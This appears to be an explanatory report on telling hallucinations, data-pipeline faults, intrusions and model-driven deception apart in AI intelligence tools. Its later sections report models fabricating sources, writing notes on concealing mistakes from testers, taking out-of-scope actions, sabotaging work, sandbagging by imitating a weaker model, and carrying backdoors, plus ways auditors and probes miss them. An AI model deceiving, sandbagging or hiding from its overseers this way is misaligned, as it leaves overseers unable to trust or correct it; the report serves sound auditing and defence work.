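Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Counting the answers instead, as in the *Corvina* example, worked about as well, so the test can also be used on commercial chatbots whose probabilities are not available.

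The researchers withheld the documents that went with the questions because models given the documents made too few mistakes to study. Their scores therefore describe answers from memory, while an intelligence analysis tool mostly answers from records. More recently, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) measured entropy over words instead of meanings in 2,000 answers from retrieved documents. At low entropy, 94% of the answers were grounded in fact, and at high entropy, 72% were hallucinated.

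But high entropy does not always mean that the model lacked information. *Beyond the Context Window* reports a manual check of 100 high-entropy failures, 67 of which came from retrieval. In those cases, the top passage was related to the question but factually contradictory. An investigator who finds scattered answers about the *Corvina* should check whether the tool retrieved two conflicting manifests before blaming the model. Poisoned training data can also scatter answers, as Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals did.

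Sorting answers by meaning can also produce errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. It could make the same mistake with "separators" and "cream separators". Reports that make many claims need more work, because the model may mention different facts each time without being unsure of any. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and ran the test on those questions.

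Newer methods mainly try to reduce the computation the test needs, since generating ten answers takes ten times as much as generating one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal states to estimate whether a single answer is a hallucination. An agency can use them only if it has access to those internal states, which the seller of a hosted chatbot may not allow.

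### Errors that repeat

The repetition test doesn't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, as Farquhar said in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the study.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Entropy over meanings scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, about as good as tossing a coin or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores are partly true by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the answers did not vary. More worryingly, in models from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors did not. Buying a bigger model may therefore remove mostly the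 errors that this test can catch.

Reasoning may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, which leaves everything else about the model the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% in the larger model. Reasoning therefore made the remaining errors harder to detect by repeating the question, though it also made errors less common. The share of problems on which the models got at most three of eight answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average. These were small models answering mathematics and exam questions, so the size of the effect in an agency's tools is unknown.

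Althoubi also cites a finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions for which more than 80% of its answers agreed. He adds that the figure is rough because the data came from students' coursework with no record of the exact model versions.

A forged record can make a false answer stable in the same way. If the only manifest the tool retrieves lists centrifuge parts, a model that follows its records closely will report centrifuge parts ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be zero. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, showed that models can follow false text closely. When they inserted common misconceptions into the retrieved passages, a standard tool built on Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. They didn't measure how much the answers varied, but those of a model that reliably copies a false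 passage should vary little.

Low entropy therefore does not prove that a claim is true. Stable answers are right more often than scattered ones, because the model is less likely to be guessing. But ten matching answers are not independent evidence, since all ten may repeat the same mistake or false record.

### Asking again without the records

The other test checks whether the false claim depends on the records. The simplest way is to ask the question ten times with the retrieved records and ten times without them, then compare the answers. For the second set, the records must be removed from the model's input. Chen and colleagues asked for the model's own answer while the retrieved text was still in view, and they caution that this is not the same as an answer given without it.

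| Answers with the records | Answers without them | What this suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same false claim every time | "I don't know", or varied answers | The claim depends on the records | Whether any record states it |
| The same false claim every time | The same false claim | The model learned it in training, or the question suggests it | Whether the claim survives a neutrally worded question |
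| Varied answers | Varied answers | The model is guessing | Whether the records conflict with one another |
| Varied answers | The same false claim every time | The records are competing with something learned in training | Which passages support the right answer |

If a false claim depends on the records and one of them states it, the model has not hallucinated. A clerk, a forger or faulty software may have put the error in the record. If no record states the claim, the model has read too much into what it received, as when it takes "separators" to mean uranium equipment. Investigators can narrow the search by removing records one at a time. They should be more cautious about drawing conclusions if the question mentioned enrichment, because that wording remains in the question after the records are removed.

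Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, evaluates a more precise version that works on the exact sentence the tool wrote. A separate model calculates how probable each word of the sentence is with the records and without them:

gap = average of (ln p with records − ln p without records)

A gap of 2 means that the records made each word about seven times as likely, on average. Sentences based on a record should have larger gaps than invented ones, so the method flags small gaps. On answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages, it rated an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one between 72% and 75% of the time. It caught contradictions and additions about equally well, so it does not distinguish between them. An AI judge that read the records and assessed each sentence did better, at 85%, but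 needed about 47 times as much computing as the version of the method that needed the least. The scoring model does not have to be the model that wrote the answer, so an agency can use the method on a hosted chatbot.

The method did worst on short factual questions, where it scored 60%. According to Bouke, this is because the scoring model can often produce a well-known answer from memory, so removing the record makes little difference even when the record supports the answer.

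For obscure facts the difficulty is the reverse, because the model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the records. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models without any documents. Every model answered at least 73% of questions correctly on a set about well-known facts, but the range was 39% to 61% on a harder set. A model's answer without records might expose a forgery that moved the capital of France, but it will not expose one about the *Corvina*'s cargo, because the model probably has no correct answer to compare with it. *ERA* (2026) proposes to predict hallucinations by scoring the conflict between a model's memory and the retrieved evidence, but a forged manifest could produce no conflict on a question like this.

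The result also depends on how well an adversary writes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, models were highly receptive to a coherent false account when it was the only outside evidence, more so than to a document in which researchers had only swapped a name. A tool that rejects documents with swapped names in testing may therefore still accept a coherent false account.

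Bouke states that his method measures agreement with the supplied sources, not truth, so it does not flag a sentence that accurately repeats a false passage. A false sentence repeated from a forged manifest would score well, because the sentence is much more likely when the forgery is present. He designed the method for a model that occasionally departs from its sources and did not test it against an adversary trying to evade it.

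A falsehood learned in training is even harder to diagnose. If the model names the same false owner for the *Corvina* with and without the records, an adversary may have planted the claim in the training text, or the model may have picked up an error that many websites repeat. The answers would look identical either way, so investigators would need to examine the training documents to tell which happened.

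## Faults and intrusions in the data pipeline

A tool can also wrongly report centrifuge parts aboard the *Corvina* when the original manifest is correct and the model accurately repeats what it received, because the pipeline between them introduced an error. Repeating the question will not expose a garbled record or a forged one.

### What goes wrong at each stage

A record can be out of date. If a shipping feed stopped updating in March, the tool will describe the *Corvina*'s March cargo to an analyst who asks about May. The document is genuine and correctly quoted, so the analyst has to notice the date. Military databases have had the same problem. According to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), some American targeting data for places such as Syria turned out in the mid-2010s to be 10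 or 20 years old. In 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old target records for North Korea, and the most important ones took more than a year.

A failed link between databases is harder to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Suppose customs inspectors opened the *Corvina*'s crates, found cream separators and recorded this in their own database. If the tool isn't connected to that database, its answer will omit the inspection but still look complete.

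Text recognition and translation can introduce errors into a record. A smudge on a scanned page can turn 40 crates into 400. The German word for a cream separator is *Milchzentrifuge*, or "milk centrifuge", so if the software loses the first half of the word at a line break, the translated cargo list will show a centrifuge. The analyst reads a fluent English sentence in which nothing marks the doubtful word.

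Cutting documents into passages can separate a claim from its caveat. A report might explain in its first paragraph that a dockworker is repeating gossip and state in its fourth that the *Corvina* is carrying centrifuge parts. If retrieval returns only the fourth paragraph, the analyst sees the gossip stated as fact. The analyst can find the problem by opening the full report.

Software that matches records by name is prone to confusing different entities, as with the two ships called *Corvina*. Most seagoing merchant ships keep one identification number for life, while their names and flags can change. The analyst may notice conflicting details, such as the *Corvina* appearing to dock in Hamburg and Singapore on the same day. The software can also make the opposite error and split one ship's history between two entries, so that the analyst sees only part of it.

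Search software normally finds stored passages through an index, which can become out of date. If a port corrects a manifest and the agency updates the stored copy but not the index, the tool may keep returning the old text. A typical sign is that the tool's answer differs from the record the analyst sees on opening the file.

Finally, the company that hosts the model may replace one version with another without telling the agency. The same question and the same records then produce different answers from one day to the next, and answers on unrelated subjects often change in style and length too.

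### The strike on the school in Minab

Missing data contributed to the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg account published in the Los Angeles Times. The account relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

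The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US records still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the compound by 2017 and had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded these changes in 2019. But according to a June Los Angeles Times article, the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the information never reached commanders.

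Another failure followed the missing link. Reviewers looked at the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the target database. The database's main system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies".

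In the officials' account, AI played a limited role. The site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. It is not clear from the account whether the software or its users recommended it. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials said these staff relied too much on the AI, but it is not clear why the staff expected it to catch such problems.

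Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault and told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data". Palantir has an obvious interest in this answer, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and according to one person these have already caught some anomalies.

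The officials also blamed the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and cuts to the teams that assess the risk to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on these teams reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

If an analyst had asked an AI tool about this site and the tool had used the target database, a log of the tool's context would have shown a genuine official record that supported the false answer. The site had been part of a military compound, so the record was neither a forgery nor a clerical error. To find the fault, investigators had to search a system that did not feed the target database.

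The Pentagon's full findings could change this account. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary had told staff not to expect publication before 3 November.

### The November 2026 breach

An intruder can cause the same kinds of error on purpose. On 24 November 2026, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into a network that US spy agencies use to analyse public and commercially available information. Volz, Pager and Barnes named the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*. A later version of the Times account, summarised by Outlook India, added the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite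 imagery. None of the accounts names the system, so it is unclear whether it was OSIRIS, the CIA's platform for open-source material.

Officials have not disclosed what, if anything, the hacker took. The Times reported only that the breach had exposed some unclassified information. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* describes stolen files but cites the Times for this. IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* notes that neither the Times nor the Associated Press established whether anyone had viewed, copied or removed the data. The system may also have held analysts' search histories and notes, but Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) found no confirmation that the hacker had reached them.

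An ODNI official said the incident had not disrupted critical capabilities or classified systems. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes an anonymous source who acknowledged some disruption but described the exposure as limited and said no other systems were at risk. The Associated Press report published by KSL, *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, quotes a person who said the issue had been resolved. The CIA declined to comment.

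Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that by 4 December officials had told the Times they were "quite confident" that the hackers had links to China. The evidence for these links is not public. One early clue was the suspected use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July. This is weak evidence, since the release was public and researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels by early November, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation".

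None of the press accounts alleges that the intruder changed any data, but the official statements do not rule it out. They address whether outsiders could see the information and whether the system still works, and a data store can still work after someone has rewritten a few manifests.

Investigators need to find out whether the intruder could write to the system as well as read from it. The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that intruders had gained privileged access in less than three hours in some attacks with Artex. Privileged access often allows a user to change records. But the alert did not mention the agencies' breach, and officials have not explained how the intruder got in or what access the intruder had.

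Analysts' searches may also have been exposed, and Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that they would reveal American intelligence priorities and blind spots. An adversary who knew that analysts were asking about the *Corvina* would also know which record was worth falsifying, either inside the system or on one of the public sites it copies. Systems like this are hard to isolate because, as the Pittsburgh television station WPXI (2026) points out, analysts of open-source material need access to outside websites.

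The breach probably doesn't explain the false report about the Chinese ship. That report circulated in the spring, and an intruder who used Artex would have got in after its release in July.

### Telling a bug from an intruder

If the port's original manifest lists cream separators but the agency's stored copy lists centrifuge parts, the record has changed since the port issued it. Four tests help investigators decide whether a bug or a person changed it.

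| Test | Result that suggests a bug | Result that suggests an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Compare stored records with the originals | Many records differ in the same way, such as every page from one scanner | A few records differ, in ways that change what they mean |
| Process the original again with the current software and the old version | The current version makes the same error and the old one does not | Neither version produces the stored text |
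| Look for other failures that began on the same date | Answers about unrelated ships and subjects also went wrong | Only answers about one ship or owner went wrong |
| Read the log of writes to the store | A scheduled job made the change | An account with no reason to edit the record made it, or the log has no entry for it |

A stored record has to be checked against an original from outside the store, such as the port's own copy, because an intruder could have changed every version inside it. If the two match, the pipeline copied the record correctly, and any falsehood was already in the original.

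Investigators usually cannot compare every record, and a random sample is much more likely to reveal a bug than an intrusion. If a bug has damaged 5% of 40,000 manifests, a random sample of 60 will include at least one damaged record about 95% of the time. If an intruder has changed three manifests, a sample of the same size has less than a 0.5% chance of including one. So a clean sample is good evidence against a widespread bug but almost none against an intrusion. To look for an intrusion, investigators should check every record about the ship in question, its owner and its port.

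Processing the original again is the most informative test when the result is clear. Software that misreads a smudge will usually misread it again. But an intruder who altered the software could cause the same repeated error, so investigators should also compare the installed program with a clean copy from its maker. The test is difficult when the suspected change is in a hosted model, because the seller may have withdrawn the old version. If the old version is still available, investigators should run both versions several times, because a single pair of answers can differ by chance.

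The date an error began can also be misleading, because it might coincide with both a software update and an intrusion. The weeks around the November breach were full of technical changes, and the NSA's internal classified network was down for days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the recent outages came from maintenance and upgrades, not a coordinated attack. IBTimes UK reports that no public evidence connects the outages to the breach.

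Write logs give the most direct evidence, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete entries or make changes through a scheduled job's account. The agency can trust a log more if it keeps a copy on a separate system that the intruder could not reach. It can also detect changes missing from the log if it kept a hash of each record, a short code calculated from the record's contents. In a case like Minab, though, the target database's log could not show the crucial event, because the fault was a failure to update the database.

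A break-in and a false answer discovered in the same month may be unrelated, because a compromised system also has ordinary bugs. Before blaming the intruder for the error, investigators need to show that the intruder changed the record behind the false answer.

### Gradual drift

Data can also change without a fault or an intruder. Drift is a gradual change that makes incoming data less like the data developers used to build and test a tool. For example, shipping companies might adopt new goods codes one by one, or more ports might issue manifests in Arabic. Each record is correct and the software works as before, but the tool misinterprets more records each month.

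The analyst sees small errors increase slowly, with no clear starting date. The errors are concentrated in the kinds of record that have changed, such as manifests with the new codes, and affect every ship that uses those codes. By contrast, a bug introduced by an update usually causes a sudden jump in errors, and a targeted attack affects a few subjects while similar records remain accurate.

A fixed set of test questions helps separate drift from a change in the tool. Suppose an agency keeps 200 questions about old manifests, along with the manifests and the correct answers, and runs them every month. If the tool still answers these correctly but does worse on new manifests, the incoming data has probably changed. If it also does worse on the old questions, something in the tool has changed, such as the model or the text-recognition software. The test needs to run the old manifests through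 the whole pipeline, because testing the model alone would miss a scanning fault.

The speed of a change is not a reliable guide to its cause. A war can redirect a region's shipping within a week, so a sudden change in the data may be genuine. An adversary can add a few false records a month, so that the error rate climbs as it would with drift. The direction of the errors can help identify the cause. New goods codes should produce many kinds of mistakes, from furniture recorded as fruit to separators recorded as pumps. If the mistakes increasingly make one country's ships look dangerous, investigators should compare those records with the originals, then check who published them.

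## Errors that serve the model's own objectives

A tool may keep making one country's ships look dangerous even when every stored record matches its original and the pipeline works. The fault may then lie in the model, perhaps because training gave it a goal that false answers serve. To blame such a goal for the false report about the *Corvina*, investigators would have to show that the model had correctly identified the cargo as dairy equipment from the manifest and reported centrifuge parts anyway because this served the goal.

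AI companies call the general problem scheming. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing another agenda. The company compares such a model to a stock trader, who can often earn more by breaking the law than by following it.

Training can also teach a model to agree with its users, because people tend to give high marks to answers that agree with them. If an analyst's question shows that she expects centrifuges, such a model will report centrifuges, and it will report separators to a colleague who expects separators.

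| Cause | What the model has to go on | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Usually no reliable answer | Often just asking again |
| Flattery | Often the correct answer | What the user seems to believe or want |
| Own objective | The correct answer | Whether a false answer serves the model's goal |

The last two overlap, because a model with the goal of winning approval would flatter people. Investigators can test for flattery by changing what the user appears to want.

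### Evidence that models mislead their users

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from its own testing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, one model failed to find earnings figures for a Californian county, so it invented them and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. During training, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly wrote instructions for its later versions on how to conceal mistakes from testers.

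In a third incident, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) correctly listed the lakes above a certain size but could not supply the web citation that the task required. It posted its answer online and cited that page. An analytic tool with permission to publish could publish a claim about a ship and cite it in the same way, and another agency's tool could then retrieve the page and count it as independent support. An investigator who found the page would probably suspect an adversary.

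OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems did not publicly name them, so outsiders cannot judge how large the difference was.

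The UK AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber operations. The model sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers, and sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway. The second behaviour is stronger evidence than an invented figure, because the model had identified the rule before breaking it. But the institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

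Reports from ordinary users are weaker evidence. According to Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026), the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected nearly 700 incidents from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, but the number of people using AI agents also grew and users chose what to post, so the figures do not measure how often models mislead people.

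There appears to be no public case of an intelligence tool misleading analysts to serve its own goal. The published accounts of the Chinese ship and the Minab strike do not suggest that this happened in either case. A classified tool could have failed in this way without the public knowing.

### The case for simpler causes

Much of this behaviour could come from training that rewards models for finishing tasks. Kalai and colleagues showed that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. A model that has learned to always supply a figure will supply one for a Californian county without any plan to deceive. OpenAI has also described an assistant that repeatedly promised to work in the background and then made up its progress. The assistant may simply have been imitating human assistants, who often write such messages.

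The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra may have a similar explanation. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping short, and OpenAI finds it difficult to teach a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. Training that made the model more persistent could also have made it overstep. OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model.

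Tests in 2025 also gave the sceptics some support. Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's and found none that was egregiously misaligned (seriously at odds with its developers' aims), although all of them behaved in concerning ways in simulated settings. Developers have since released much more capable models. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several companies sabotaged code and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems.

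The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about hiding mistakes are harder to explain as eagerness to finish a task. But if testers penalise the mistakes they see, training will reward a model for concealing them, which could produce a habit of concealment without any wider aim. A habit and a goal can look the same to an analyst in any one answer, but they should differ over many answers, because a goal should produce false answers mainly where they serve it.

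### The matched-question test

Investigators can look for this pattern by asking the model the same questions in two versions that differ only in its presumed interest in the answer. Suppose they suspect that training gave the model a goal of producing reports that people act on. They take 200 manifests for cargoes they have confirmed to be harmless. In the first version, they tell the model that commanders will act on any report of weapons parts. In the second, they tell it that its answers will go into an archive that nobody reads.

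The tool misstates the cargo in 24 of 200 answers in the first version and in 10 of 200 in the second. The error rates are 12% and 5%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. To see whether luck could explain it, investigators compare the gap with its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

standard error = √(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.028

Here 0.085 is the error rate over all 400 answers, and 0.915 is the share without errors. The gap of 0.07 is about 2.5 standard errors. If the two versions had the same underlying error rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 80 tests.

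This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both sets use the same manifests. McNemar's test takes account of this by counting only the manifests on which the two versions disagree:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of manifests the tool got wrong only in the first version, and c is the number it got wrong only in the second. If the tool got four manifests wrong in both versions, b is 20, c is 6 and the gap is 2.7 standard errors.

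Investigators should choose which interest to test before they see the results. If they test 20 interests, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will produce a gap of 2.5 standard errors or more by luck.

Investigators also need to rule out other effects of the wording. Mentioning commanders raises the stakes, which alone might lead a cautious model to report more threats. A third version could state that commanders will act only on reports that clear a ship. A model whose objective is to have people act on its reports should then err toward clearing ships, while an overcautious one should still err toward reporting threats. To check for flattery, investigators can add that the commander hopes the ship is innocent.

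In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran a similar comparison. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and had another model look for flaws in their answers. The reviewing model found some flaws even in the work of harmless models. But the saboteurs showed a wider gap between company tasks and other tasks than a harmless model did, even on a type of question that two of them had not seen in training. The two kinds of task may differ in difficulty, so the researchers needed the harmless model to show how large a gap to expect. An agency should likewise run its matched questions on a second model from another developer.

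An adversary could produce the same gap, 24 errors in one version and 10 in the other, by poisoning the training data with examples in which messages to commanders always warn of weapons. A model could also learn this pattern from genuine military messages, which mostly reach commanders when something is wrong. A gap therefore shows that the errors depend on who will use the answer, which is evidence against random hallucination, but it does not show why they do.

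Finding no gap between the two versions is also weak evidence if the model can recognise a test. A manifest with an artificial note about commanders may not look like real work, and a model that misleads people only in real work would then answer both versions correctly. Questions taken from the tool's own logs are harder to recognise as tests.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The matched-question test only works if investigators already suspect a particular goal. Finding an unknown goal is harder. Researchers have measured how hard by planting a goal in a model and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is.

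In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that searched the model found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents attempted the same search, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agents. The agents' success depended heavily on tools for reading the model's internal states and a search engine over its training data, and an agency that rents a hosted model usually has neither.

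The auditors did much worse in a second experiment that year. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do worse than they can. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the gap between their scores with and without it had to be at least 10 percentage points and pass McNemar's test. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

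Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were underperforming on purpose. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts, compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be harmless, and examine internal states, but they could not train the models. They classified one model correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They rated each harmless model more than 90% likely to be underperforming on purpose, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperforming models.

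Cedar was hard to catch because the researchers had trained it to imitate a weaker model. Its wrong answers closely resembled that model's genuine mistakes, so the auditors found nothing suspicious when they read them.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. After they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply on several tests, and they identified it. Overall, they still got only two of the five right. Some harmless models also improved after one example, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

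Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues gave five models, including the three saboteurs, to a human auditor and an automated one. The human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. Its summaries averaged over about 2,100 conversations, and the few conversations that exposed the other two saboteurs were lost among many examples of odd behaviour. An agency reviewing a tool's answers could make the same mistake if it looked only at average scores.

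Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One of these behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is especially relevant to intelligence work. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Each run allowed ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool raised it more than about two percentage points above chatting alone.

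The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that develop gradually during ordinary training, as a model's own objectives would.

### Reading internal states

A model that has the correct answer but gives a different one may carry signs of this in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. Researchers train probes on examples of honest and deceptive answers to recognise these signs. They score the probes on the same scale used for the hallucination tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

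Probes can work very well under the conditions they were built for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes in earlier research scored 0.96 to 0.999 at detecting a model's strategic deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion, and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason step by step.

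The results deteriorate when conditions change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment in which probes averaged 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after further training, even though that training had not targeted the probe. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more suspicious than deceptive ones. In the paper's own experiments, however, probes built from a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000 on a model whose training had rewarded false answers, which suggests that the model still represented the truth. Investigators would first need to show the same about the *Corvina*, but the experiment required a version of the model and a set of questions under the researchers' control.

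A probe with a high score can also miss many falsified records. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results scored 0.979. When the researchers set it to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral steps, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. If the rates from the 2% setting held for 10,000 answers from an analytic tool, ten of them deceptive, the probe would flag about six deceptive answers and 200 honest ones.

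The researchers ran another model over these records of Google's Gemini at work and used a probe to read that second model's activations. This is useful for an agency that cannot access the activations of the model it rents, but the probe may be detecting signs of falsification in the text rather than an intention to falsify in the model that wrote it.

Probes can also flag harmless habits. Taylor and colleagues' probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also flagged models that overused double negatives, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

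### Scanning for backdoors

An ordinary evaluation will miss a backdoor if the cue that triggers it never comes up. Much of the concern about backdoors in language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes their models as helpful under evaluation but harmful when the context changed, for instance when the instructions gave a particular year. The harmful behaviour survived later safety training meant to remove it.

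Safety training therefore does not reliably clean a suspect model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more specialised training has since made backdoors easier to remove, even without knowledge of the cue, but that no method yet guarantees a clean model. It also reports that probes scored above 0.99 at detecting when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Such a probe gives a warning only once the cue has appeared.

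Scanners try to find the cue in advance. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. On six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working cue for most but not all. A backdoor that changed the *Corvina*'s cargo in otherwise normal prose would vary its output in a similar way, so the lower success rate on those six models is probably the better guide to whether a scanner would find it.

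Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the cue by examining the model's parameters, without running the model. In tests on small models, this method identified part of the correct cue in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the method, it found the cue in none of 16 backdoors, and the adaptation did not make the backdoors less effective.

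*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces phrases similar to a backdoor's cue. On a model whose backdoor responds to a marker containing the word "deployment", the method suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Investigators could use such phrases to decide which subjects to test, but they would still have to find the exact cue to show what the backdoor does.

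A clean scan does not rule out data poisoning. The false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's study needed no trigger, so a scanner that looks for one would find nothing.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Investigators can ask the model why it reported centrifuge parts, but its explanation is also generated text. In one of the cases collected from X, a coding agent invented a dataset to support its claim that it had fixed a fault. When the user objected, the agent wrote that it had been rushing so that the user would "stop being angry". That explanation is consistent with flattery, but it is also a plausible apology to an angry person, and the model might have written it whatever the cause of the error.

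A model's confessions and denials can both be false. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models readily admitted their planted behaviour at first, but further training made them much less likely to do so. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal states to try to make the answers more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

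Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can expose a hidden aim. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their aims, and such text may be becoming less revealing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations found a substantial fall in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Investigators should check an admission against the records and the matched questions, and should give a denial very little weight.

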